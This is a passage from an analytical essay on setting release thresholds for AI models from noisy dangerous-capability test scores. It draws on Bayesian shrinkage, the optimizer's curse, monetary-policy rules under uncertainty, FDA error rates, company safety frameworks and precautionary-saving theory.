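The choice of prior can matter more than the score. Suppose the developer trained the new model with far more compute than the old ones, and a forecast based on compute gives 65 instead of 50. The score of 62 is below that forecast, so shrinkage raises the estimate to 63.5. The chance of being over the line is 18 percent, more than seven times as high as with the prior mean of 50.

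The score is weak evidence about which forecast was better. A result of 62 is only 1.4 times as likely under the prior centred on 65 as under the one centred on 50. A developer that gave the two forecasts equal weight before the test should afterwards give 58 percent to the first and 42 percent to the second, which leads to an estimate of 60.4 and an 11 percent chance that the model is over the line. That is a better summary of what the developer knows than either forecast alone. The developer should write down its prior before it sees the score, because it has a commercial interest in concluding afterwards that it had expected a weak model.

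### Estimating a prior from many cases

Empirical Bayes methods estimate the prior from a collection of similar cases, each measured with noise. Moon (2025), in *Optimal Policy Choices Under Uncertainty*, applies them to a government that is changing its spending on many policies and knows their costs and benefits only from imperfect studies. She sorts the policies into types, because programmes for children, for example, tend to have higher returns than programmes for adults. The average estimate within a type gives the prior mean. The variance of the estimates is too large to use as the prior variance because it includes the noise, so she subtracts the average noise variance:

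estimated τ² = variance of the estimates − average noise variance

Moon then estimates the shape of the prior from the standardised results, computes a posterior mean for each policy and bases spending on those means. She proves that the resulting welfare approaches what a planner who knew the true prior would achieve. In some of the same cases, welfare does not approach that level when spending is based on the raw estimates.

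An AI developer could estimate the prior variance from its past forecasts. Suppose it forecast the scores of eight earlier models and its errors had a variance of 200. If the test noise accounts for 100 of that, the remaining 100 is the prior variance, which gives the τ of 10 in the running example.

Eight cases give only a rough estimate of the variance. If the errors are normal, the 95 percent interval around the estimate of 200 runs from about 87 to 828. After subtracting the noise, τ² could be anywhere from zero to about 730, and λ from zero to 0.88. The score of 62 then gives an estimate between 50 and 60.6, and the chance of being over the danger line ranges from almost zero to 16 percent. The developer could add cases from other companies' models or other capabilities, but the more widely it looks, the less those cases resemble the model it has to decide on.

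### When the prior is out of date

If AI progress speeds up, a prior based on older models will be too low. If models like the new one now average m + d but the developer still uses m, its estimates will be too low by (1 − λ)d on average. With λ at 0.5 and a prior 15 points too low, the average error is 7.5 points. A noisier test increases the error because the developer relies more on the prior.

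Shrinkage with a fairly old prior can still beat the raw score on average squared error, the usual statistical standard. In the example, if the prior mean is off by d points, the average squared error is 50 + d²/4, which stays below the raw score's 100 until d reaches about 14. But squared error treats overestimates and underestimates alike, and underestimates are worse for a developer deciding on a release. If the right prior mean is 65 and the developer uses 50, it will report a 2.4 percent chance of danger when the right figure is 18 percent.

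A developer can check for this problem in its record of forecasts. If the forecasts are sound, scores should vary around the prior mean with a standard deviation of √(τ² + σ²), which is 14.1 points here. One score 12 points above its forecast is unremarkable, at 0.85 standard deviations. Four models in a row would beat their forecasts by an average of at least 12 points only about 4 or 5 percent of the time.

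The developer can also widen the prior to allow for a change in the trend. Raising τ from 10 to 15 increases the estimate from 56 to 58.3 and the chance of danger from 2.4 to 8 percent. Vaeth's results also show that, for symmetric, log-concave noise, a more precise symmetric prior always pulls the estimate closer to the prior mean, so a developer that is too sure of its forecast will respond too little to a surprising test score.

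### Picking the safest-looking checkpoint

Noise causes an additional error when the developer tests several versions of a model and picks the one with the highest score. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that the option with the highest estimated value will, on average, be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased, because the highest estimate is likely to be one with a positive error.

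In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the estimate of each has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates overstates the chosen option's value by 0.85 on average. With ten options the figure is 1.54, and with thirty it is about 2. The error shrinks when the options really differ, because the best one then tends to have the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their original figures, which had shown the error shrinking too quickly. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected error is 0.54, not the 0.22 they first reported, even though the decision-maker picks the best option 73 percent of the time.

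A developer looking for a safe checkpoint chooses the one with the lowest score, and that score tends to be too low. Suppose three checkpoints all have a true capability of 60 and the test noise has a standard deviation of 10 points. The lowest score will average 51.5. With ten such checkpoints, it will average about 45, so the chosen checkpoint will look about 15 points safer than it is. Rerunning a test and keeping the lowest score has the same effect. Keeping the highest score from several prompts raises the estimate instead, which may offset some of the bias from weak elicitation.

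Smith and Winkler recommend shrinkage as the remedy, which means combining each noisy estimate with a prior. If the prior is right, the posterior mean of the chosen option is correct on average, however many options there were. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician recalls helping to write a similar hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which appeared a year after Smith and Winkler's.

For checkpoints of one model, the prior has to reflect how similar they are. If late training barely changes the capability, most of the difference between their scores is noise, and the developer should pull every score strongly toward the group average. If three nearly identical checkpoints score 52, 62 and 72, the estimate for each should be around 62 before any adjustment for the earlier forecast. An outside reviewer can make this correction only if the developer reports all three scores.

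### Damped responses in economic policy

Central banks also act on imperfect information. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, considered a policymaker who is unsure how strongly a policy works. Reinhart (2003), in *Making Monetary Policy in an Uncertain World*, summarises the lesson that a central bank that doesn't know how much its interest rate affects spending should change the rate less than it would if it knew. He adds that later research found exceptions to this rule.

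The reason is easiest to see with one target. Suppose the policymaker wants to change an outcome by 1 unit and an action of size a changes it by βa. The policymaker's beliefs about β have mean x and variance σ². The expected squared miss is

(1 − ax)² + a²σ²

The second term grows with the size of the action, because a bigger action also magnifies the error in x. The best action is

a = x / (x² + σ²)

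With no uncertainty it would be 1/x. If x and σ are both 1, the policymaker should do half of what would be right if the estimate were certain.

Brainard's policymaker is uncertain about the effect of an action, whereas an AI developer is mainly uncertain about what it is measuring. Orphanides (1998), in *Monetary Policy Evaluation With Noisy Information*, studied a closer parallel. Economists had proposed rules that set interest rates according to current inflation and the output gap, the difference between what the economy produces and what it could produce sustainably. In simulations, rules that reacted strongly to both did much better than the Federal Reserve had. But the simulations assumed that the Fed knew both accurately at the time, even though statisticians often revise the figures years later.

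Orphanides compared the estimates Fed staff had in 1980–1992 with the figures available at the end of 1994. The inflation errors had a standard deviation of 0.69 percentage points. The output gap errors lasted longer, with about 91 percent of each half-year's error carrying over to the next. When he added noise of this kind to the simulations, the supposedly optimal rules made the economy less stable than it had actually been. Rules designed to account for the noise reacted less, especially to the output gap, and the Fed's actual record was about as good as the best of them.

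The comparison with history is rough, since Orphanides used a very simple model and inflation fell substantially over the period. The finding about the rules is stronger because he tested the same rules in the same model with and without noise.

He also shows that damping, or reacting less to raw data, is a shortcut. The best policy in his model first estimates the true state of the economy from everything the policymaker knows, then responds to that estimate as strongly as if it were certain. Economists call this certainty equivalence. Shrinkage is a simple version of the estimation step, while damping combines the two steps and performs less well. A developer that has already shrunk its score therefore shouldn't also damp its response just because the score was noisy. It needs a separate reason for caution, such as the greater harm from an unsafe release.

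### The cautious rule

Shrinkage and Brainard's rule both depend on a prior, which may be wrong. In *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics*, Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf (2026) show how badly the two methods could perform in that case, for a broad class of economic decisions. In their model, a policymaker has one or more instruments, such as an interest rate, and wants to hit one or more targets, such as inflation and unemployment in each future quarter. Each instrument has a fixed effect on each outcome, but the policymaker sees only noisy estimates of those effects. The loss is a weighted sum of the squared misses. The risk of a rule is its expected loss for a given set of true effects.

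The comparison covers three rules. The plug-in rule treats the estimated effects as exact, much as the raw-score rule treats a test score. The do-nothing rule ignores the estimates and keeps the current policy. The cautious rule is the damped rule that Brainard made popular among economists. It assumes almost nothing about the effects in advance, and with one instrument and one target its formula is x / (x² + σ²), where x is now the noisy estimate.

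The plug-in rule can have infinite risk. With one target, its action is 1/x, which is very large when the estimate x is close to zero. If the true effect is 1 and the estimate is 0.1, the rule takes an action of 10 and misses the target by 9, for a loss of 81. The loss would have been 1 from doing nothing and 0.81 from the cautious rule with σ equal to 1. Halving the distance from zero halves the chance that the estimate falls within that distance but roughly quadruples the loss, so the expected loss is infinite. This is true however small the noise is, unless the true effect is exactly zero. With one instrument, the risk is also infinite for two targets. It is finite for three or more, but some patterns of correlated noise make it arbitrarily large.

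Doing nothing gives the best guarantee against the worst case. With one target, its loss is always 1, and no rule can guarantee less because the policy might have no effect at all. The cautious rule offers the same guarantee and does better whenever the policy works. With more than one target, doing nothing becomes the only minimax rule. To see why, suppose there are two targets of 1 and the policy moves the two outcomes by equal amounts in opposite directions. An action a with effects β and −β then has a loss of

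(1 − aβ)² + (1 + aβ)² = 2 + 2a²β²

Doing nothing gives a loss of 2, and any action gives a larger loss. A policymaker who responds to the data will sometimes act in this situation, so every such rule has a worst-case loss above 2. The result holds only if such effects are possible, and Montiel Olea and colleagues argue that ruling them out would take quite detailed knowledge. With at least two targets and two instruments, doing nothing is also the only rule that minimises the worst-case shortfall from the oracle, which is the measure that corresponds to welfare loss in the release decision.

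They still recommend the cautious rule because its worst case is only slightly worse than doing nothing. With one instrument and normal noise, its risk is at most 10.4 percent higher, for any number of targets. They found this figure by a numerical search from a million starting points, and have proved a looser limit of 16.9 percent. When the estimates are good, the rule gets close to the oracle's result, whereas doing nothing does so only if the oracle would also do nothing.

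They also applied the rules to US interest-rate decisions, with 40 targets (inflation and unemployment in each of 20 quarters). The cautious rule's changes were about 71 percent as large as the plug-in rule's. In 10,000 simulated datasets, each rule beat the other about half the time, and the median difference in loss was almost zero. But the cautious rule prevented the largest losses. The plug-in rule's average loss was higher by 10.2 percent of the loss from doing nothing, and in the worst 1 percent of cases it lost several times as much as doing nothing would have.

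### Unbiased and noisy, or precise and biased

Policymakers often have to choose between a noisier estimate and a more biased one, and Montiel Olea and colleagues advise them to choose the noisier one. Under the cautious rule, more noise leads to smaller actions, and the worst-case loss stays the same however noisy the estimates are. The rule doesn't protect in this way against a bias of unknown size. Even with one target, the possibility of a very small bias makes doing nothing the only minimax rule. For economists, this means choosing local projections over vector autoregressions with few lags. Local projections estimate a policy's effect at each future date separately. They are less precise, but the autoregressions can be systematically wrong.

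Kovner is less pessimistic about unknown bias. She thinks the best response may be much the same as without bias, although the results may be worse. The two views are compatible if the unknown bias is as likely to be positive as negative, because it then averages out but can still do harm in the worst case.

A developer that averages over a prior would weigh bias and noise in yet another way. Suppose one test is unbiased and has noise with a standard deviation of 10 points, while a second has noise of 4 points and an unknown bias with a standard deviation of 6. If the developer runs each test once, their average squared errors are 100 and 16 + 36 = 52, so the second test is better. Running each test four times cuts the noise variance to a quarter but doesn't reduce the bias, so the errors become 25 and 4 + 36 = 40, and the unbiased test is better. The advice to prefer unbiased tests is therefore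 strongest when the developer can repeat the tests or is planning for the worst case.

### How a release decision differs

These results about economic policy assume that the policymaker can choose an action of any size. A central bank can make 71 percent of a planned rate change, but a developer choosing between release and hold has only two options. In a closer case from Moon's work, each policy has its own spending limit and no other cost of change. The planner should then go all the way to the limit, up or down, depending on whether the policy's expected net benefit is positive. Shrinkage matters in that case only if it changes the sign of the expected net benefit. Likewise, lowering a score from 62 to 56 matters to a developer only if it changes the release decision.

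The economic models also use a quadratic loss, in which overshooting and undershooting by the same amount are equally bad and large misses are much worse than small ones. In the release example, an unsafe release has a loss of 99 and a needless hold has a loss of 1, regardless of the size of the miss. The loss can't exceed 99, so the raw-score rule can't have infinite risk, and the 10.4 percent limit doesn't apply either.

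Certainty equivalence also fails when the loss is not quadratic. An estimate of 56 with a standard deviation of 7.1 leaves a 2.4 percent chance that the model is over the danger line. With a standard deviation of 3, the same estimate leaves a chance of less than 2 in a million. A central bank in Orphanides's model would respond identically to both estimates, but a developer may have good reason to hold back the first AI model and release the second.

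## Setting the score that triggers a hold

A model that scores 62 has a 2.4 percent chance of being over the danger line. Whether that chance is small enough to justify release depends on how many times worse an unsafe release would be than a needless hold. A developer that can roughly estimate this ratio can calculate the highest chance it should accept, and from that the test score at which it should hold.

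### The posterior-probability rule

Let p be the posterior probability that the model is over the line, C(unsafe) the cost of an unsafe release and C(hold) the cost of a needless hold. Releasing the model is a mistake with probability p, so its expected loss is p × C(unsafe). Holding it is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × C(hold). Releasing has the smaller expected loss when

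p × C(unsafe) < (1 − p) × C(hold)

which rearranges to

p < C(hold) / (C(hold) + C(unsafe))

With losses of 1 and 99, the developer should release only if p is below 1 percent. At a score of 62, the expected loss is 2.36 for releasing and 0.98 for holding, so the developer should hold even though it is almost 98 percent sure that the model is safe.

If the prior is right, this rule has the lowest expected loss of any rule that uses the same score, because it picks the better action at every score.

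An outsider can also work backwards from a release decision to the trade-off it implies. A developer that released the model at a score of 62 would be acting as if an unsafe release were less than about 41 times as bad as a needless hold (0.976 / 0.024 ≈ 41), even if it had never chosen that ratio.

The cost of an unsafe release is itself an average, because many models over the line would never cause a disaster. Suppose releasing such a model brings a 10 percent chance of $300 billion in damage. C(unsafe) is then $30 billion, and if a needless hold costs $300 million, the ratio is 100 to 1. (These figures are as invented as the rest of the example.)

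### From a probability to a test score

In a normal distribution, 1 percent of the probability lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. Writing z for that number, the developer releases the model only if

posterior mean + z × posterior standard deviation < D

The posterior standard deviation is 7.1, so the estimate has to be at least 16.45 points below the line, at 53.55 or less. Each extra point of score raises the estimate by half a point, and an estimate of 53.55 corresponds to a score of 57.1. In general,

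trigger score = m + (D − m − zτ√(1 − λ)) / λ

where m and τ are the mean and standard deviation of the prior and λ is the weight that shrinkage gives to the score. The trigger score in the example is about 57, which makes the safety margin 13 points.

| Prior mean | Noise | Trigger score | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 62 | 8 |
| 50 | 10 | 57 | 13 |
| 50 | 20 | 46 | 24 |
| 65 | 10 | 42 | 28 |
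| No prior | 10 | 47 | 23 |

Every prior here has a standard deviation of 10. The lower the capability a developer expected before testing, the higher the score that triggers a hold. If a model scores 55, a developer that expected a capability of 50 can release it, but one that expected 65 has to hold it, because it has more reason to think that the low score was luck. A developer should expect to hold about 95 percent of the models that it expects to have a capability of 65.

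More noise usually calls for a larger margin, but not always. With a prior mean of 50, the chance of danger before any test is 2.3 percent. That is already above 1 percent, so the developer needs good evidence of safety before it can release, and a noisier test has to give a lower score to provide it. With a prior mean of 45, the chance is only 0.6 percent, so the developer would release the model untested and needs good evidence of danger before it holds. Raising the noise from 10 to 40 then raises the trigger from 62 to 86, well above the danger line. The arithmetic is correct, but a developer with a confident forecast could use it to combine a very poor test with a very lax trigger, and I would be suspicious of any release that depended on it.

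Test bias and uncertainty about the danger line also affect the trigger. If the developer believes weak elicitation lowers its scores by 5 points, give or take 3, it should hold at a measured score of about 52 instead of 57. If it estimates that the line is at 70, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the trigger falls to about 50 even with an unbiased test.

### What each rule loses

The table compares the rules over all the models and scores the example allows. The losses come from numerical integration over the prior and the noise.

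| Rule | Holds at scores above | Chance of a needless hold | Chance of an unsafe release | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always release | – | 0% | 2.28% | 2.25 |
| Shrunk estimate against the line | 90 | 0.09% | 2.13% | 2.11 |
| Always hold | Every score | 97.7% | 0% | 0.98 |
| Raw score against the line | 70 | 6.4% | 0.83% | 0.88 |
| Posterior-probability rule | 57 | 28.6% | 0.13% | 0.41 |
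| Full information | – | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Holding a model only when its shrunk estimate reaches the danger line of 70 is hardly better than releasing every model. The estimate reaches 70 only when the score reaches 90, and a dangerous model rarely scores that high. The developer holds only 6 percent of the models over the line under this rule, compared with 64 percent using the raw score and 94 percent using the posterior-probability rule.

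If the trigger stays the same, shrinkage does worse than the raw score in this example, even though it gives a more accurate estimate. Surprisingly high raw scores are often overestimates, but they raise alarms, and false alarms do little harm here. Shrinkage removes most of the false alarms, but it also removes the true ones. A developer that starts shrinking its scores therefore has to lower its trigger at the same time.

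The error comes from comparing the shrunk estimate directly with the line, not from shrinkage itself. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the acceptable chance would be 50 percent and the right trigger would be 90. The loss would then be 0.02 with shrinkage and 0.07 with the raw score. The posterior-probability rule also uses shrinkage, but for release it requires the shrunk estimate to be at least 16.45 points below the line.

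The trigger of 57 has a low expected loss only if the developer's forecast of 50 is right. If the right forecast was 65, the expected loss is 1.63, compared with 0.69 for either always holding or using the no-prior trigger of 47. If 50 was right, the trigger of 47 has an expected loss of 0.58, compared with 0.41 for the trigger of 57. Ignoring the reassuring forecast therefore raises the expected loss by 0.17 when the forecast is right and lowers it by 0.94 when the forecast is 15 points too low. A developer that gives the higher forecast at least a one-in-five chance of being right does better with the trigger of 47.

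### Caution without a dislike of risk

Under the posterior-probability rule, the developer holds back 31 percent of its models, although only 2.3 percent are dangerous. This caution comes entirely from the difference between the losses of 99 and 1. The derivation doesn't assume that the developer dislikes risk. It weights each loss by its probability and adds the results, so a certain loss of 1 counts as much as a 1 percent chance of losing 100. A developer that also disliked risk would treat an unsafe release as worse than 99 and set an even lower trigger.

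Because the caution comes from this ratio, the ratio has a large effect on the trigger:

| Cost ratio | Highest acceptable chance | Trigger score | Share of models held | Loss with this trigger | Loss with the raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 10% | 72 | 6% | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 99 to 1 | 1% | 57 | 31% | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| 999 to 1 | 0.1% | 46 | 60% | 0.68 | 8.34 |

At 9 to 1, the best trigger is slightly above the danger line, and the raw-score rule is almost as good because shrinkage and precaution happen to roughly cancel. At 999 to 1, the developer has to hold most of its models, including many that score below the average it expected. The raw-score rule would then be far worse than always holding, which loses 0.98.

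A developer is unlikely to know the ratio to within a factor of ten, and the direction of its error matters. Suppose the true ratio is 99 to 1. If the developer assumes 9 to 1 and sets its trigger at 72, its expected loss is 1.02, slightly worse than if it ignored the test and always held. If it assumes 999 to 1 and sets the trigger at 46, its expected loss is 0.59, so overestimating the danger by a factor of ten is better than underestimating it by as much.

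Needless holds may also do more harm the more often they happen. Gekker and colleagues warn that people can lose trust in tests that are too strict and then pay less attention when a real danger appears. With a trigger of 57, more than nine out of ten holds are needless. A developer that uses such a trigger should tell its staff and the public to expect mostly false alarms, or they may conclude from a run of them that the test is useless.

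### Models close to the trigger

Whatever score triggers a hold, the result for some models will depend mostly on luck. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) analyses this problem in manufacturing. Factories often approve a supplier's process if an index called Cpk is at least 1.33. The index is the distance from the average product to the nearer specification limit, divided by three standard deviations. Factories usually estimate it from about 20 to 50 parts, then treat the estimate as the true value.

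Jiang and Yang prove that when the true index is exactly 1.33, the chance of approval approaches one half as the sample grows. (The proof excludes a process centred exactly between its two limits.) More data makes the estimate more precise, but its errors still fall about equally on both sides of the threshold. The range of true indices for which the result is close to a coin toss does shrink. Its width is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of parts. By their formula, with 30 parts, a process has between a 25 and a 75 percent chance of approval if its true index is between about 1.20 and 1.46. With 120 parts, the range is half as wide.

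The same happens to an AI model with a true capability of exactly 70. If the developer compares its raw score with the line, the model passes half the time, however many times the developer runs the test. With a trigger of 57, it passes only 10 percent of the time. Models with a true capability of 57 now pass half the time instead, but the possible mistake with them is a needless hold, a less harmful error that counts as a loss of 1.

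Jiang and Yang note that many manufacturers use a similar remedy. They approve a process only if the lower confidence bound on its index, a pessimistic estimate, clears the threshold. The no-prior trigger of 47 works the same way, because a model avoids a hold only if its score plus 2.33 standard deviations of noise stays below the danger line.

A developer can undo the margin by retesting whenever it dislikes the result. If it tests a model with a true capability of 70 three times and keeps the lowest score, the chance of passing rises from 10 to 27 percent. The developer should instead set the number of runs beforehand and average the scores. Averaging four independent runs cuts the noise to 5, so the developer can raise the trigger to 62, and the same model then passes about 5 percent of the time.

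Gekker and colleagues advise testers to agree on thresholds when designing a test, since a dispute is far more damaging once the results are in. They also recommend measuring ability near the critical level, not only at it. For the developer in the example, this means including tasks that separate a model at 50 from one at 60. Testers would learn little about scores near the trigger from a test made only of tasks that a model at 70 can barely do.

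### Error rates in drug approval

Drug regulators face a similar choice, because chance can make an ineffective drug look effective in a trial or hide the benefit of one that works. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) conventionally asks for a result that an ineffective drug would produce at most 2.5 percent of the time, whatever the disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, call this figure arbitrary and trace it to other industries, particularly manufacturing. They replace it with an error rate calculated from the harm each kind of mistake would do.

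In their model, a drug either works or does nothing except cause side effects. Approving a useless drug costs each patient c₁ and rejecting a good one costs each patient c₂. To estimate c₂, they use a measure of how severe the disease is:

severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people with the disease)

Years lived with disability count less for milder conditions. Applying the same formula to the harm done by medical treatment in the United States gives 0.07, which they use as c₁ for every disease. They start from a 50 percent chance that the drug works. They also count the harm from the trial, since some participants take a useless drug and each additional participant delays a good drug for everyone else. They then compute the number of patients and the approval threshold that together minimize the expected harm.

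| Disease | Severity | Patients in each half of the trial | Best chance of approving a useless drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 1,373 | 14.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2,087 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

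For most patients with pancreatic cancer, missing a drug that works is much worse than taking one that doesn't. The best trial is therefore small and lenient, with a high false-positive rate (the chance of approving a drug that doesn't work). Prostate cancer is less severe by this measure because good treatments exist, so the usual rate of 2.5 percent is too lenient. The published version of *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) gives ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer.

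These percentages give the chance that a useless drug passes, whereas the release rule uses the posterior probability that a model is dangerous, given its score. But the two methods have the same structure, because minimising expected loss means approving a drug when the posterior probability that it is useless is below c₂ / (c₁ + c₂). That limit is 91 percent for pancreatic cancer and a little over 40 percent for prostate cancer. The AI developer's limit in the example is 1 percent because, in contrast to the pancreatic cancer case, wrongly approving is treated as far worse than wrongly holding back.

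Montazerhodjat and Lo also work out what kind of disease would justify the conventional standard. A 2.5 percent error rate with the usual trial sizes would be best for a disease with a severity of 0.02 to 0.04 and about 15,000 to 25,000 patients. Almost all of the 25 leading causes of death they studied are more severe than that.

The results are sensitive to the prior. If the chance that a pancreatic cancer drug works is 60 percent instead of 50, the optimal false-positive rate rises from 27.9 to 51.2 percent, so a useless drug would pass more often than not. Montazerhodjat and Lo think the FDA is well placed to form good priors because it sees confidential data from the whole industry. But a lenient standard could also attract weaker drugs into trials, which would make the old prior too optimistic.

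The costs are also open to dispute. A single figure of 0.07 for side effects can't be right for every drug, and a drug that helps a little is neither of the two kinds in the model. People also judge the costs differently depending on what they stand to lose. Montazerhodjat and Lo point out that a dying patient may worry less about side effects than a company facing lawsuits does. They suggest that a panel of patients, and perhaps doctors, companies and policymakers, should estimate the costs, while FDA officials keep the final decision.

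Regulators have made more progress on using priors than on weighing the harm from wrong decisions. The FDA's draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), describes how companies can use earlier evidence in a trial's main analysis. One example is Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections that the agency approved in 2022 after an analysis that combined two trials. The draft also describes using shrinkage to estimate how well a drug works in different groups of patients. But as a critical commentary, *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), points out, the first method the draft proposes for defining success is to calibrate the analysis to a chosen rate of false approvals. A trial that uses a prior may therefore still have to meet an error rate that doesn't account for how severe the disease is.

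### Estimating the costs for AI

Drug researchers can take deaths and disability from national statistics. Nobody has comparable data on the harm from releasing an AI model above a danger line. Anterola and colleagues argue that companies have set their thresholds ad hoc and with little justification, and they propose expected harm as a common unit for misuse. For each type of attack, they calculate

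expected harm = number of attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

The harm the AI model adds is the difference between this figure with the model and without it. They then multiply that difference by a number for the form of release. The number is 1 for public access through the company's servers and less than 1 for access limited to selected users. It can be more than 1 for publishing the model's weights (the numbers that define it), because users can copy the model and strip out its safeguards. In the terms of the release example, each form of release has its own C(unsafe) and its own trigger. A score low enough for release to selected users may be too high for publishing the weights.

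Anterola and colleagues describe their inputs for cyber attacks as illustrative. They start from the yearly damage from cybercrime worldwide, which has a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. This tenfold range doesn't include the uncertainty about how much a model adds to the damage, and in the example a tenfold change in the cost ratio moves the trigger by 11 to 15 points. For biological weapons, they conclude that the evidence is too thin to support any number.

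The developer also has a conflict of interest. It bears most of the cost of a needless hold, through lost sales, but outsiders would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. If it counts only its own losses, it will use too low a ratio and set its trigger too high. Montazerhodjat and Lo's division of labour would also suit AI. A panel that includes people exposed to the harm would estimate the losses, and someone else would decide whether to release the model.

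### Margins in company policies and the EU Code

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic aimed for a sixfold safety buffer in "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, and planned to test at every fourfold increase. The buffer's main purpose was to keep a model from crossing a danger line between two tests. If effective compute grows fourfold before the next test, only a factor of 1.5 remains to cover everything else, including errors in the test. Anthropic did not derive the sixfold figure from measured noise. The policy's later wording, "sufficiently far away", did not specify a number.

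Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are closer to a statistical trigger score, because they include a buffer partly meant to cover noise. To work out how large that buffer should be, a developer would still need to estimate the test's measurement error and decide how harmful a mistaken release would be compared with a mistaken hold.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), expects companies to use state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out the risk. This makes sense under the posterior-probability rule, since a crude test is enough when a model is nowhere near the line. The Code also requires a safety margin. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template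 based mainly on the Code, lists three things that the margin should account for:

- changes in the source of the risk, such as improvements in the model after testing
- weaknesses in the assessment, such as poor elicitation, perhaps judged from past cases
- the chance that someone gets around the safeguards

The first two are mostly biases in the developer's score, and the third concerns the safeguards, so ordinary noise from having few tasks or runs gets little attention. The template gives no number for the margin and no method for calculating one. A law firm's summary, *EU's general purpose AI code*, says the developer's task is to "quantify the safety margin", which goes further than METR's wording.

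METR's template gives a number for one of its danger lines, the cyber tier, which a model reaches when it succeeds half the time on challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Suppose a developer's estimate of this task length is typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction. With no prior, and if wrongly releasing a model is 99 times as bad as wrongly holding one, the trigger would be 8 / 2^2.33, or about 1.6 hours. A developer that waited for a measured result of eight hours would release half of the models that are exactly at the danger line.

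To set such a trigger, a company first has to say how much risk it will accept, and the written policies are weakest on this point. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining the risk they would tolerate, often because they used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition.

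The criteria are demanding for a young industry, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, and several companies have rewritten their policies since. A low score also reflects only what a company has put in writing, and the company may be more careful in practice. But whatever the scores, they point out, a company that states no tolerance still has one, implied by the safeguards it chooses, and outsiders have difficulty checking it. Publishing only the measured noise would not solve this, because with the same test and prior, a developer could defend a trigger of 72 or 46, depending on a cost ratio it never has to disclose.

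## What a prudent saver does with a noisy signal

A developer's caution about releasing a model depends on a cost ratio that somebody has to choose. In economists' theory of precautionary saving, a household's caution follows from its own preferences about spending. Precautionary saving is the extra money a household puts aside because its future income is uncertain, beyond what it would save if it were sure to receive the average. The theory began with savers who know the odds they face, and later work added noisy signals and learning.

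### Why uncertainty raises saving

Suppose a saver lives for two periods, starts with wealth w and will receive an income y in the second period. There is no interest, and both periods matter equally. The saver chooses first-period consumption c₁ to make the following as large as possible, where u is the utility of consumption and E stands for the expected value:

u(c₁) + E[u(c₂)], with c₂ = w − c₁ + y

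At the best choice, moving a little spending from one period to the other gains nothing, so

u′(c₁) = E[u′(c₂)]

Here u′ is marginal utility, the value of one more unit of spending. For a saver who dislikes risk, marginal utility falls as spending rises (u″ < 0). Uncertainty about y raises marginal utility in the bad case and lowers it in the good case. It increases saving only if the rise is larger than the fall, so that average marginal utility goes up. This happens when u′ is convex (u‴ > 0), meaning that its graph flattens out as spending rises.

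For example, suppose wealth is 10 and income is either 4 or 16 with equal probability. A saver who knew income would be 10 would consume 10 in each period. With logarithmic utility, the marginal utility of consuming c is 1/c. If the saver still consumed 10 in the first period, marginal utility would be 0.1 in that period and either 1/4 or 1/16 in the second, which averages 0.156. Saving another unit would therefore add more expected utility in the second period than it would take away in the first, so the saver cuts first-period consumption to 8.44.

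Now suppose utility is quadratic, u = c − c²/40. Marginal utility is then a straight line, 1 − c/20. It is 0.8 when c₂ is 4 and 0.2 when c₂ is 16, for an average of 0.5, which is also its value when c₂ is certain to be 10. The saver therefore consumes 10 now, as if there were no risk. This is the same certainty equivalence as in Orphanides's model, where the central bank's loss was also quadratic.

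The quadratic saver dislikes risk and would give up about 1.7 units of wealth to exchange the gamble for a certain income of 10. But saving adds the same amount to second-period spending whether income turns out to be 4 or 16, so it doesn't remove the gamble. When u′ is a straight line, the average value of that added spending doesn't depend on how far apart the two incomes are. Leland (1968), in *Saving and Uncertainty*, was the first to show that dislike of risk leads to extra saving only if marginal utility is also convex.

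### Measuring prudence

In 1990 the economist Miles Kimball named this property prudence and gave it a measure. A risk to future income has the same effect on saving as a certain income cut of some size ψ (psi). For small risks,

ψ ≈ ½ × variance × (−u‴ / u″)

The ratio −u‴/u″ measures prudence. The formula for the most a person would pay for insurance is similar, but it uses −u″/u′, the usual measure of risk aversion, instead of prudence. In the logarithmic example, prudence is 2/c and the risk works like an income cut of about 3.1. The saver spreads the cut over both periods, so c₁ falls by about 1.6. With the same income risk but a wealth of 100, c₁ would fall by only 0.3.

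Writing A for risk aversion and P for prudence, differentiating A with respect to consumption gives

A′ = A(A − P)

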